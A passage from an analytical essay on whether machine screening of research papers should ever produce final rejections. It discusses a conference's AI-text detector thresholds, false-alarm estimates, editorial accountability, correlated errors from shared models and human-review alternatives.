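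| Outcome | Detector score | Additional grounds | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected without ordinary appeal | 0.9 or more | None | 77 |
| Rejected without ordinary appeal | 0.8 or more | An author with several suspicious solo papers, or with another desk rejection | 79 |
| Rejected without ordinary appeal | 0.5 or more | Authors denied using AI or made no declaration | 22 |
| Rejected unless authors supplied evidence | 0.8 to 0.9 | None | 123 |

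The score is the share of a paper's passages, each about 100 words long, that Pangram flagged as machine-written. Authors who could appeal had to provide a version history showing that the ideas predated the AI edits and that people had checked the text afterwards. The chairs placed the burden of proof on authors because they thought the research community should not have to do the work of making finer distinctions.

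The chairs ran the detector on 159 papers from a 2022 conference, written before ChatGPT existed, and none scored 0.5 or more. By the audit arithmetic, the false alarm rate is therefore at most about 1.9%, or 18 of the track's 969 submissions. The chairs also cite audits that put the rate below 0.1%, or about one paper.

However, those older papers couldn't have been copy-edited with ChatGPT, which the rule allowed. To test permitted uses, the chairs had an LLM edit one passage from each of ten papers. The detector flagged none, but ten clean results are compatible with a false alarm rate as high as 26%. A whole paper would need many flagged passages to reach the cutoff, so the rate for whole papers is probably much lower. But Kim and colleagues cite a test of five detectors, which frequently labeled human-written reviews as machine-written after an LLM had polished them.

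This is the closest a major conference has come to a final machine rejection, at least for the 77 papers rejected solely on their scores. But the detector assessed who wrote the text, not the quality of the argument, so the case provides no evidence about the accuracy of quality screening. It is more relevant as a precedent for how a venue might treat the people it rejects. A year earlier, NeurIPS had given each desk-rejected position paper two independent passes and was considering a public appeals process.

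### Whether a machine's rejection should ever be final

The case for making machine rejections final begins with the time human review takes. *AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review* (Porsdam Mann, Aboy and colleagues) cites an estimate that reviewers spent well over 100 million hours on reviews in 2020. It also cites an experiment at a medical journal in which reviewers found on average only two of eight serious weaknesses that researchers had planted, and 16% found none.

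King and Worthington (2026) report in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* that, by every measure they could construct, AI reviews are now better than reviews from well-paid experts. If so, it is hard to argue that a human must read every paper because only a human can read it well. But a review that is more useful to an editor may still not be a reliable basis for rejection, and the studies of machine scores suggest that ranking papers is a separate problem from reviewing them.

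Final rejection by a machine should also be compared with current practice, in which editors desk-reject many papers alone and few venues audit those decisions. Boos cites an analysis of 266 desk-rejection letters in which nearly 60% gave only a generic reason. A machine could at least give authors specific criticisms within minutes, so they could submit elsewhere without waiting the average 13 weeks for a first decision.

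An editor who rejects a paper can be asked to explain the decision and can lose the job for making bad ones. Boos reports that the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, says editors must not use generative AI to make publication decisions. Boos argues that the opt-in rejections may fall outside this rule because no editor adopts the verdict, and compares them to an author deciding not to submit yet. The comparison is strained because the author did submit. A venue that uses a model to reject papers has made a decision, and someone there should be accountable for it.

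The other main objection is that a shared model may reject the same authors everywhere. Suppose 1,000 good papers each go to three venues, and each venue wrongly rejects 4% of them, for a total of 120 false rejections. If the venues' errors are independent, there is only about a 6% chance that even one paper is rejected by all three. If the venues use the same model and its verdicts are consistent, the same 40 papers are rejected every time. The average error rate is the same in both cases, but the shared model concentrates all the errors on those 40 papers and their authors.

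Human errors aren't independent either. Porsdam Mann and colleagues cite evidence that reviewers who know the authors' identities favor famous names and prestigious institutions, and that identical research gets lower ratings when the English seems non-native. An author disadvantaged by these biases also faces them at every venue. A shared model would still be worse in one respect, because an author who keeps submitting can hope for a different editor next time.

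A rejection rule also changes what people write. Jessica (2026), in *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*, distinguishes checks for integrity violations, such as fake citations, from filters that use detectable signals to judge scientific quality. She argues that authors will shift their effort toward whatever the filter rewards, so venues should state their assumptions and let researchers dispute them. She doubts that any automated filter can be immune to gaming. That seems right, and it makes a final rejection harder to defend than a flag, because authors who refuse to game the filter have no human reviewer to persuade.

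Venues can also reduce the reviewing load without using machines to judge papers. Since October 2026, ACL Rolling Review has capped submissions to match reviewer capacity. It guarantees a review only if a qualified contributor agrees to serve and vouches that the paper is ready for a top conference. The first judgment then comes from a named person, though this requirement may disadvantage authors who don't know anyone qualified.

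A conference can keep most of the savings from an automated first pass without making the machine's rejections final. If one person reads each of the 4,000 flagged papers, 4,000 readings replace 16,000 reviews. That keeps three quarters of the savings, or more if a reading is quicker than a review. However, tired readers may simply confirm the flag. The conference could test for this by secretly adding some papers that the machine had scored well and counting how many the readers send on to review.
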